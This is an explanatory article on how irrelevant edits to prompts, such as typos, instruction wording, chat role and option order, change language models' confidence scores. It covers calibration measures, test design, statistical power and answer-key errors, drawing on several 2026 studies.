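# Input perturbations that raise model confidence, and what they mean for calibration

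## What a confidence score is and what it is used for

A confidence score is a number that people read from an AI model and treat as the chance that the model's answer is right. Developers could use it to decide which answers to check before anyone acts on them. That works only if the score depends on things that bear on the answer, but often it also depends on irrelevant details, such as the wording of an instruction, a typo or a stray paragraph. A surface change, which papers usually call a perturbation, is an edit that leaves the question and its right answer the same. The confidence shift is the score after the edit minus the score before it.

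Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that changing the prompt can greatly change a model's confidence in the same answer. They collected short answers from five open language models to questions from four public datasets, then measured the probability each model gave its own answers after two different prompts. One prompt was the question followed by "Answer:". The other, which the models had used to produce the answers originally, asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, and the answer came after "Guess:". The average score was 0.149 after the first prompt and 0.732 after the second, although the answers, and therefore the number correct, were the same. If a system withholds every answer that scores below 0.5, the choice of prompt can determine whether a user gets an answer.

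### How to read a score from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it computes a number $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Token confidence is a score that comes from the probabilities along the way. For an answer $s$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and an input $x$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

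$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, x)$$

Multiplying the probabilities of three tokens, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, gives a confidence score of 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, which is 0.71 here. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so there are no probabilities to combine.

Token confidence is hard to interpret when a model answers in free text. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing and divide the probability among them. A low score can therefore come from doubt about phrasing. Written reasoning can make the score misleadingly high. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability of C as the final answer mostly reflects that sentence. Michael,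 BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they tried to compare token probabilities with other scores. It is a serious limit because many leading models now reason in writing before they answer.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. The reply may be a percentage, a probability, or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high" that researchers map to numbers. The model generates this reply as ordinary text, often with round numbers. In one test by Michael and colleagues, chat models without extended reasoning gave a multiple of five 91.4% of the time, and reasoning models did so 61.1% of the time. By comparison, fewer than 1% of token probabilities fell on such round values.

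P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the two approaches. A second prompt gives the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of the token "True". If an interface doesn't provide token probabilities, the second prompt can ask the model to write the number instead. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used this method with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. P(True) can differ from the confidence a model states alongside the same answers. DeepSeek's P(True) averaged 0.776 on trivia answers of which 90.9% were right, although its stated confidence was close to accurate.

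Confidence scores also don't have to obey the rules of probability. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models about each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, one at a time. Only one option can be right, so the four scores should add up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the average total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on whether the score was P(True), a percentage or a phrase.

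Sample agreement needs no self-report. One puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many of the $K$ new answers match the original answer $c$:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[c \text{ matches sample } k]$$

Agreement between repeated samples can serve as a confidence score, on the reasoning that a model's answers stay the same for facts it has learned and vary when it guesses. However, some wrong guesses also repeat. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers appeared again in all three extra samples, as did two of Sonnet 5's eight. The score is also coarse, since three samples allow only four possible values.

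Semantic entropy, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, applies the same idea to meanings. One samples about ten answers and sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers give a value of 0 if they all have the same meaning, 0.64 if they split 8–1–1 among three meanings, and 2.30 if every meaning is different. A high value is a warning here, and it describes the question rather than any single answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates confidence, the chance that a specific answer is right, from uncertainty, the spread over all possible answers.

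A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes the model's hidden state (the vector of numbers inside the network at one token) and outputs a probability. It needs training first, usually on answers already marked right or wrong. Kossen and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether semantic entropy was high or low, which doesn't require marked answers. Their probes carried over to new tasks better than probes for correctness did, but performed worse than the sampling methods, which take far more compute. A probe can work even at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

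Access often settles the choice, because companies that serve models over an interface frequently restrict token probabilities and keep hidden states to themselves.

| Score | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text output | A few more tokens |
| P(True) | Token probabilities (text output for the written version) | One short call |
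| Sample agreement | Text output | One call per sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text output, and a second model to compare meanings | Total cost 5 to 10 times that of a plain answer |
| Probe | Hidden states and a training set | Almost none after training |

### Level and ranking

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Five answers have a confidence score of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a score of 0.8, and three of those are right.

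Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: answers with a score of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time. Here they are right 60% of the time, and the answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time. Mean confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.70, and the difference of 0.15 is the overconfidence gap. Expected calibration error (ECE) makes the comparison group by group. One sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and computes

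$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and mean confidence. The example gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. ECE equals the gap because both bins are off in the same direction. With some bins too high and others too low, the gap could be zero and ECE still large. The result also depends on how many bins one chooses; ten of equal width is a common choice.

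The Brier score avoids bins. With $p_i$ for the score of answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

which is 0.225 for the ten answers; lower is better. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the score is $p$, the expected value is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest when $p = q$, so an honest score always does best on average, and statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule. A blind guess among four options with an honest score of 0.25 earns 0.1875, a useful figure to keep in mind.

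AUROC measures ranking quality. It is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties at half weight:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 8 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. Guessing would give about 0.5.

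A threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a decision. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers clear the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{p_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{p_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 0\}}{\#\{p_i \ge \tau\}}$$

At a threshold of 0.85, the example has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%, compared with a 30% error rate for all ten answers.

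If all ten answers instead get a score of 0.7, the average accuracy, ECE falls to 0, which is perfect, and even the Brier score improves, from 0.225 to 0.21. But AUROC drops to 0.5, and every threshold keeps either all ten answers or none, so nobody could use this score to find the three errors. Subtracting 0.4 from each of the original scores has the opposite effect. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC stays at 0.62, but ECE rises to 0.25. A measure of how closely scores match accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well they rank answers, and vice versa.

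Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, ran a larger version of this exercise, with 100,000 simulated questions of random difficulty and ten answers to each. A constant score of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50, as expected. A score equal to the chance of success on each question, regardless of the answer given, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The second result is more worrying because the score is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question, yet it does well on both kinds of measure.

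All of these figures depend on correct marking, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their automatic marking had counted as wrong, corrected several of the marks and dropped one disputed question. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet.

### Abstention, monitoring and escalation

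In abstention, the system gives no answer because its confidence is too low. In monitoring, the system answers anyway, and the score flags outputs for later inspection or feeds a running average that someone watches. In escalation, the system passes the case to a person or to a stronger model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists abstention, human review and routing to stronger models among the reasons to care about calibration.

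These uses depend on different properties of a score. A team with time to review fifty cases a day can take the fifty lowest scores, which requires only that the ranking be right. A rule such as "answer only above 90%" also requires the level to be right. A running average is the most vulnerable to surface changes. If a new prompt template raises every score by a tenth, the average rises even if accuracy has stayed the same or fallen. Hu and colleagues add that the stakes are higher when a model works as an agent, because each decision to act, check or ask for help affects later steps, and one misjudged step can derail the task.

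### How well calibrated current models are

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found overconfidence in the image and text classifiers of the time. Language models add a complication because their input is free text. Sclar and colleagues (2023) showed that changes in prompt format that don't affect meaning can substantially change a model's accuracy, but this left open how such changes affect confidence.

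Michael and colleagues conducted the broadest recent study of general overconfidence, a preregistered test of 11 models on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The direction of the gap varied with difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and most were underconfident on easy science questions.

The LifeEval test was built to isolate the effect of difficulty. The model gets a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year margin, models stated 34.2% on average, while the actual figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%. Stated confidence changed with difficulty, but by less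 than the actual probability did. The nine-point gap therefore reflects the mix of questions as much as the models, and a harder mix would have widened it. Reasoning models did much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and actual probability, compared with 0.48 for the rest. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared both versions of their six open models on a general-knowledge test. The average ECE of token confidence was about 0.06 for the raw versions and 0.22 for the chat versions in their normal format, although the chat versions answered more questions correctly.

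Newer commercial models differ widely in how reliable their confidence scores are. ConfidenceBench put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103 each, about level with the 0.105 of a single human volunteer. Five of the 15 did worse than the 0.1875 that comes from guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the more recent models but came last at 0.367, so a later release does not guarantee a better score. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, found a similar difference between two stronger models. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly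 overconfident when the evidence was buried. Results were better still on plain trivia. Meyer and colleagues measured an ECE below 0.05 and an AUROC above 0.93 for the stated confidence of both models they tested, though on only 99 questions with fewer than ten errors per model.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tests confidence scores on unsolved mathematics, at the far end of the difficulty scale. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then to try to resolve them. These scores are forecasts about a problem, not confidence in a finished answer, but the same measures apply. Over the 87 conjectures that passed an audit, the mean forecast was 0.617 and the success rate 0.103, with an ECE of 0.513. The selection probably inflates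 the gap, since choosing problems that a model rates highly favours the ones it overrates. AUROC was still 0.714, though this figure is rough because it rests on nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures with a forecast of 0.75 or more, so coverage at that threshold is 20% and selective risk is 76%, compared with a failure rate of 90% on the whole set.

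## How to test whether a surface change moves confidence

The tester asks a model each question twice, once in its original form and once with a surface change, and compares the two confidence scores. This is difficult because an edit can change a question's meaning without anyone noticing, and an average can hide the answers that went wrong.

### Choosing the changes

Most tests draw on the kinds of change below, and each kind can stop being trivial in its own way.

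| Kind of change | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, letter case, punctuation | "captial" for "capital" | The typo spells another word |
| Instruction wording | "Give your best guess" for "Answer the question" | The new wording asks for a different kind of answer |
| Answer slot | "Answer:" moves from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply | A space now precedes the answer, so its first token changes |
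| Chat role | The same answer appears in the user's turn or the assistant's turn | The prompt now implies who gave the answer |
| Option order | The right option moves from B to D | The answer key still has the old letter |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph on another subject precedes the question | The paragraph turns out to bear on the answer |
| Tone | The question opens with a plea or a compliment | The request changes along with the tone |

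Chat role is the most debatable surface change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the question and answer the same but placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. If users are wrong more often than the model, the answer's source is evidence about whether it is correct, so some change in confidence would be reasonable.

Ready-made sets of changes save work and make results comparable, since two teams that both test "typos" may otherwise make quite different edits. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an open-source service from IBM with 68 changes in 11 families. They include typos, dropped words, look-alike characters, layout changes, emotional openings and paraphrases, and one family returns the text unchanged as a control. Each call makes exactly one change. The caller can supply a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so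 that the same call always gives the same text, except when a language model has to write the change, as with paraphrases. To combine changes, the caller feeds the output of one call into the next, and the order matters. For example, title case followed by a word merge turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", but the reverse order gives a different result. Tran marks eight changes as out of scope, including some that hide instructions in invisible characters, because they add content to the prompt.

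*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a test suite built at Meta that applies changes to existing benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The four groups of changes are word-level edits, padding (extra quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the text), added context and paraphrase. The published results cover only accuracy, which typos and padding often lower by several points, so anyone using the suite to test confidence also has to record the confidence score. Both tools edit text, so reordering options, moving the answer slot or swapping chat roles requires a separate script.

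### Checking that the meaning survives

Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the expected answer stays the same and the text still contains everything a reader needs to reach it. This criterion suits a confidence test because the same answer key has to be valid for both versions.

Simple rules can prevent some surface edits from changing a question's meaning. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered French questions from seven kinds of task by dropping apostrophes, omitting accents and replacing letters with neighbouring keys, as often happens in everyday typing. They left numbers, formulas and key terms unchanged. They also excluded edits that would produce a different word, such as *d'eux* ("of them") becoming *deux* ("two"), and typos that spelled another common word. Two language models then compared every altered question with its original. Three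 people reviewed the questions that a model had flagged or for which it had returned no valid verdict, along with a random 5% of all questions. The team then replaced four of the 4,200 questions.

Brittlebench's check focused on the four riskiest word-level edits: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. A model judge found that only 5 of 2,400 altered questions had lost something essential, for a reported preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures involved words that carry the logic of a question. For example, splitting "greater than" can change a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous. Three expert annotators labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. Because the judge flagged almost nothing, most of the 6% disagreement may be questions that a person considered damaged. The true preservation rate for these edits could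 then be closer to 94%, unless part of the disagreement was about the type of damage.

Tran's check gave lower figures. His judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the meaning as unchanged every time for layout, punctuation style and padding, but only 74% of the time for word-level edits. Part of the difference arises because the judge assessed whether the meaning was the same, and two texts can differ somewhat in meaning and still have the same right answer. Tran's figures also come from six input texts, so they are more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to individual changes.

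Tran's method is worth copying. A judge may call two texts equivalent because they hardly differ, so Tran also measured edit distance, the number of single-character edits between them relative to their length. The median was 0.13 for changes to characters and as high as 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts had changed. As a negative control, he gave the judge the out-of-scope changes, which do alter the content. It accepted 15% of those as equivalent, compared with an average of 67% for the rest.

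A change can be too strong to count as trivial even if the right answer stays the same. In Brittlebench's default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. Yu and colleagues' typo and accent changes altered about 5% of the words in the milder version and 10% in the stronger one. A careful person reading a text with half its words misspelled would be less sure of the answer and would sometimes get it wrong. The model's confidence should therefore fall too, and a wrong answer no longer shows that the model is sensitive to trivial changes. Combining changes has the same effect. Romanou and colleagues found that some pairs of changes cut the MMLU accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by as much as 45%.

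It helps to test a surface change at more than one strength and to report the strength with each result. Yu and colleagues made the stronger version of each question by keeping every edit from the milder version and adding more, so any difference between the two comes from the additional edits.

### Holding the answer fixed or letting the model answer again

In the fixed-answer design, the tester takes an answer the model has already given, places it after each version of the prompt, and reads the probability the model assigns to it. Kim and Kang used this design to compare the two prompts in the previous section. The answer and its grade stay the same, so any change in the probability must come from the surrounding text. The design also works for stated confidence if the tester inserts the answer and lets the model write only the confidence number. Xia and colleagues summarize such results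 with a robustness score, which is one minus the average spread of confidence across equivalent prompts with equivalent answers.

The confidence score and the correctness grade have to refer to the same answer. The probability of the dataset's reference answer is always available, but the model may never have given that answer.

A fixed answer also tends to score higher after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang took two answers to each question from the same model, one from a prompt that asks for a guess and a probability, and one from a prompt that asks only for a short guess. The two answers scored almost the same on average after a bare question, which had produced neither, with a difference of 0.008. The first answer scored 0.187 higher than the second after the prompt that had produced the first. A model picks an answer because it is probable in that context, so selection explains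 some of the rise in an answer's score when it is placed after its own prompt. Researchers can check for this by collecting answers from both prompts and scoring every answer after each prompt.

The alternative is to let the model answer again after each change, as it would in actual use. Yu and colleagues did this with six open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. They computed a probability for every option, took the most probable option as the answer, and used its probability as the confidence score. This score mixes changes in the model's confidence in an answer with changes in which answer it chooses. With the stronger edits, Qwen3-8B's average confidence in its chosen answer fell by 1.03 percentage points, while the probability of the correct option fell by 1.61. When the correct option loses its lead, the confidence score becomes the probability of the option that replaced it.

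For a deployed system, a sensible first step is to have the model answer the altered prompts, which shows whether users would notice a difference. The tester can then separate the questions whose answers changed from those whose answers stayed the same, and rescore the original answers with the altered prompts. If confidence in the original answers also rises, the surface change affects the score directly. If confidence rises only where the answers changed, the model has switched to answers that it scores higher.

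### Measuring the change

If both versions contain the same questions, the change in the overconfidence gap is

$$\Delta \text{gap} = \Delta \text{mean confidence} - \Delta \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose a surface change raises mean confidence from 0.80 to 0.83 and lowers accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 0.09, from 0.02 to 0.11. Higher confidence accounts for 0.03 of this increase and lower accuracy for 0.06, so looking only at the gap could lead someone to overestimate the effect on confidence. Lowering the confidence scores would not restore the lost accuracy.

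When the answer is fixed, the accuracy term is zero, so the entire 0.583 change in the gap from one of Kim and Kang's two prompts to the other comes from confidence.

The French study shows how the two terms combine when models answer again. The table gives the changes in percentage points from the original questions to the stronger edits, over 3,360 test questions. The gap column is calculated from the two columns before it.

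| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.79 | −1.03 | +0.76 | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.31 | −1.46 | −0.15 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.68 | −1.41 | −0.73 | +0.80 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −1.34 | −1.10 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.16 | −0.81 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.63 | −0.49 | +0.14 | +0.19 |

Mean confidence fell in all six models after these edits. The gap between confidence and accuracy still grew in four of them, because accuracy fell further. All six models date from 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so larger or newer models may behave differently.

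The sign of the gap before the edit matters because lowering a gap that is already negative can worsen calibration. Qwen3-32B's gap fell by 0.73 points, but its ECE rose by 0.80. The model was probably underconfident on the original questions, since the rescaling that best fitted its scores raised its top probabilities. A further fall in confidence would have moved its scores further from its accuracy.

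Mean confidence also doesn't show how the shifts are distributed. An average rise of 0.03 could come from every score rising by 0.03, which few users would notice, or from one score in ten rising by 0.30 while the rest stay the same. A rise of 0.30 is enough to raise a doubtful answer from 0.55 to 0.85. Reporting the upper tail of the shifts, such as the 95th percentile, distinguishes the two cases.

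If the system has a confidence threshold, one should also count the answers that cross it in each direction, because coverage alone can mislead. If 40 answers in 1,000 rise above the threshold and another 40 drop below it, coverage is unchanged, but the system now releases 40 answers that it would have withheld without the surface change. The most important number is how many of those 40 are wrong.

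Threshold crossings need extra care with stated confidence, because models use so few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Rescaling confidence*, found severe bunching on factual questions, mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2's accuracy at the value it stated most often was on average 10 points below that value. If hundreds of answers share a score of 0.95, a threshold of 0.94 keeps all of them and a threshold of 0.96 keeps none. A small change in wording that shifts the model's most common value by one step can move many answers across a threshold at once, so counting crossings at several thresholds is safer.

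AUROC shows whether the change reordered the answers by confidence. If it falls while the answers are fixed, the edit has raised confidence in some wrong answers relative to right ones, and shifting all the scores by the same amount won't undo that. If the model answers again, which answers are correct can change along with the confidence scores, so it is best to also compute AUROC on only the questions whose answers stayed the same.

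### What averages hide

More answers can change than the change in average accuracy suggests, because some become right while others become wrong. With the stronger edits, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 1.79 points, but 5.89% of its answers changed. Of all its answers, 3.42% went from right to wrong, 1.64% went from wrong to right, and the remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. In a more extreme case, which Tran reports from a study still in progress, swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" barely changed each model's accuracy on a science test but changed around fifty of its answers.

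Overall calibration error can hide harm in the same way. The ECE of Qwen3-14B improved slightly, from 6.49% on the original questions to 6.02% with the stronger edits. But among answers with confidence between 0.4 and 0.5, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 50.91% to 33.58% while mean confidence stayed at about 46%. Confidence in this range went from about 5 points too low to about 12 points too high, and a user could not have detected the change from the score alone.

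ECE barely changes, partly because the bin is small. The two percentages fit about 110 and 135 of the 3,360 answers, and an error of 12 points in 4% of the answers adds only 0.5 points to ECE. ECE also measures the size of an error but not its direction, so the bin was already adding about 0.16 points when its scores were too low.

The example is better as an illustration than as evidence about Qwen3-14B. With bins of that size, the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points. That would be convincing for a bin chosen in advance, but Yu and colleagues picked this one out of dozens. The two bins also hold different questions, because an edit moves answers into and out of a bin. To see what happened to particular questions, one has to group them by their original scores and follow each group.

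Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model had originally answered correctly and split them into quarters by how far the top option led the second. With the stronger edits, the quarter with the smallest lead accounted for between 83% and 94% of the newly wrong answers in five models, and for 63% in Gemma-3-4B. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 hardly became more common. For Qwen3-8B they rose from 7.74% to 7.95% of all answers, or seven more errors in 3,360 questions, and for Qwen3-32B they fell from 2.80% to 2.47%. A system that answers only when confidence is above 0.8 would therefore have let through few additional errors, but one that sends a case to a person only when confidence is below 0.4 would have been much more exposed to them.

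Pooling different tasks can also hide harm. When Qwen3-8B had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the stronger keyboard typos cut its accuracy from 75.63% to 67.50%, yet ECE improved from 7.71% to 6.69%. The Brier score, summed over all options, worsened from 0.342 to 0.403. However, this comparison has only 160 questions, too few for a dependable ECE. With 16 answers in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of about 8% by chance.

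### How many questions the test needs

Pairing each question with itself removes most of the noise, because hard questions are hard in both versions. Let $h$ be the share of answers that go from right to wrong and $g$ the share that go from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy over $N$ independent questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - (h - g)^2}{N}}$$

For Qwen3-8B, this gives a standard error of 0.39 points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.76 points either side of the 1.79-point loss. Yu and colleagues report almost the same interval, from 1.05 to 2.53. With two separate groups of 3,360 questions, the standard error would have been 1.08 points and the interval would have included zero. Achieving the same precision without pairing would have required nearly eight times as many questions.

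To plan a test, one can turn the formula round. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% level, the number of questions is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.84\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the change per question. If 5% of answers flip between right and wrong, detecting a loss of one point takes about 3,900 questions, and a loss of two points takes about 970. Changes in confidence are often easier to detect. If the confidence shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15, about 440 questions are enough to detect an average shift of 0.02. A test with a few hundred questions can therefore show that confidence rose while saying very little about whether accuracy fell, and such a result should not pass for evidence that accuracy held steady. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a similar calculation and a simulation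 for cases where the two sets of results are correlated.

ECE and AUROC have no such simple formula, so researchers usually use a paired bootstrap. They draw $N$ questions at random, with replacement, from the $N$ in the test, keeping both versions of each question together. They recompute every measure on this sample, repeat the process many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Kim and Kang used 10,000 repetitions, with 734 to 1,155 questions for each combination of model and dataset. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used a paired bootstrap for ECE, but tested confidence with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes and directions of the shifts.

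The sampling unit has to be the whole question, because treating ten paraphrases of one question as ten independent questions makes the confidence interval too narrow. Mistakes of this kind appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for standard errors with grouped and paired data. Yu and colleagues also sampled questions together if they shared a reading passage.

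The same paper recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under conditions with no real difference. For confidence, this means running the original questions twice and treating the second run as the altered version. If the model samples its answers at random, some scores will rise sharply between the two runs, so the largest increases after an edit can only be interpreted by comparing them with these. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so they treat their estimate of how much prompts matter as an upper limit that includes ordinary randomness.

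Testing many changes also produces chance findings. Yu and colleagues made 48 comparisons (six models, two edit strengths and four measures) and applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Only two of the twelve accuracy losses remained significant, those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with the stronger edits. None of the changes in ECE remained significant, so the small ECE differences in the table above could all be noise.

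### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and has a mean confidence of 0.90, but 5% of the answer keys are wrong. Its measured accuracy is about 86%, so it appears overconfident by about 4 points even if it is perfectly calibrated. AUROC falls too, because some of the answers with the highest confidence are correct but marked wrong.

Errors of this size occur in well-known tests. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The corrections raised the accuracy of eight leading models by an average of 7 to 10 points, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had been faulty. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the audit of AI agents from the previous section, a provisional review of the marks reduced the number of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers with a stated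 confidence above 80 also fell, to about half, although many confident errors remained.

The marking rule can affect the overconfidence gap as much as the answer key does. Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or formed part of it. When they required an exact match, accuracy on three of their datasets dropped from 0.493 to 0.387. The overconfidence gap therefore rose by 0.106, although the answers and confidence scores had not changed.

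Statistics can reduce the number of answer keys that need checking by hand. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used the results of many AI models to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then flagged the questions whose results did not fit those estimates. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the others.

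Pairing each question with its edited version gives some protection against errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong and the model gives the true answer both times, the question counts as an error both times and doesn't affect the change in accuracy. A wrong key can still hide a real loss, since a model that abandons the true answer after an edit was already getting no credit for it. Edits that alter the meaning are more dangerous because they make the key wrong in only one version. If 1% of the edits change the right answer and the model answers those edited versions correctly, measured accuracy falls by up to one percentage point while confidence stays high, a drop about as large as most of the losses in the French study. Before reporting a result, a tester should therefore read the questions with the largest shifts and those where a confident right answer became a confident wrong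 one.

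## What changes when the answer stays the same and the prompt does not

With a fixed answer, confidence shifts can be very large or hardly noticeable, depending mostly on which words of the prompt change.

### One answer after three prompts

Kim and Kang tested 20 settings, pairing each of five open chat models (7 to 9 billion parameters) with each of four datasets: trivia, school science, common misconceptions and a selection from MMLU. They compared the bare question with the original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability. They also tried the bare question with "Answer:" moved from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply.

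| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Bare question, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Original prompt, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Moving "Answer:" made little difference. The original prompt raised the mean score almost fivefold and improved the ranking of the answers in all 20 settings. After the original prompt, right answers averaged 0.833 and wrong ones 0.658. The ranking is useful, but the average wrong answer's score still suggests it is probably right.

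Average ECE was about the same for both prompts only because increases and decreases in individual settings cancelled out. In a typical setting, ECE changed by 0.287. Token confidence was too low in 18 settings after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so average accuracy must lie between 0.42 and 0.46, about halfway between the two mean scores. The original prompt gave the better calibrated score in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 0.5, and in none where it was below 0.5. In 12 of the 20 settings, then, the higher score ranked answers better but was less well calibrated.

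The prompt can also change which kind of confidence score ranks answers better. Stated confidence, which was the same throughout, had an AUROC of 0.702, better than token confidence after the bare question but worse than token confidence after the original prompt.

Kim and Kang tested whether the original prompt has an advantage because the model chose its answers there. They used a second set of answers, from a prompt that asked only for a short guess. For these answers, AUROC was 0.573 after the bare question, 0.730 after the prompt with the probability request, and 0.775 after the short-guess prompt. Ranking was best after the prompt that produced the answers, but most of the improvement over the bare question also appeared after a prompt that didn't produce them.

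Larger models were no more stable. In four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, ECE changed by 0.31 to 0.36 on average, and AUROC rose in every setting. The base versions of the five original models, which had no chat training, showed about half the change in ECE, and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. That comparison is rough because base models often didn't answer in the requested format, and for one of them only 12% of the questions were usable. All the models were open and answered without reasoning first, so the size of the effect in current reasoning models is unknown.

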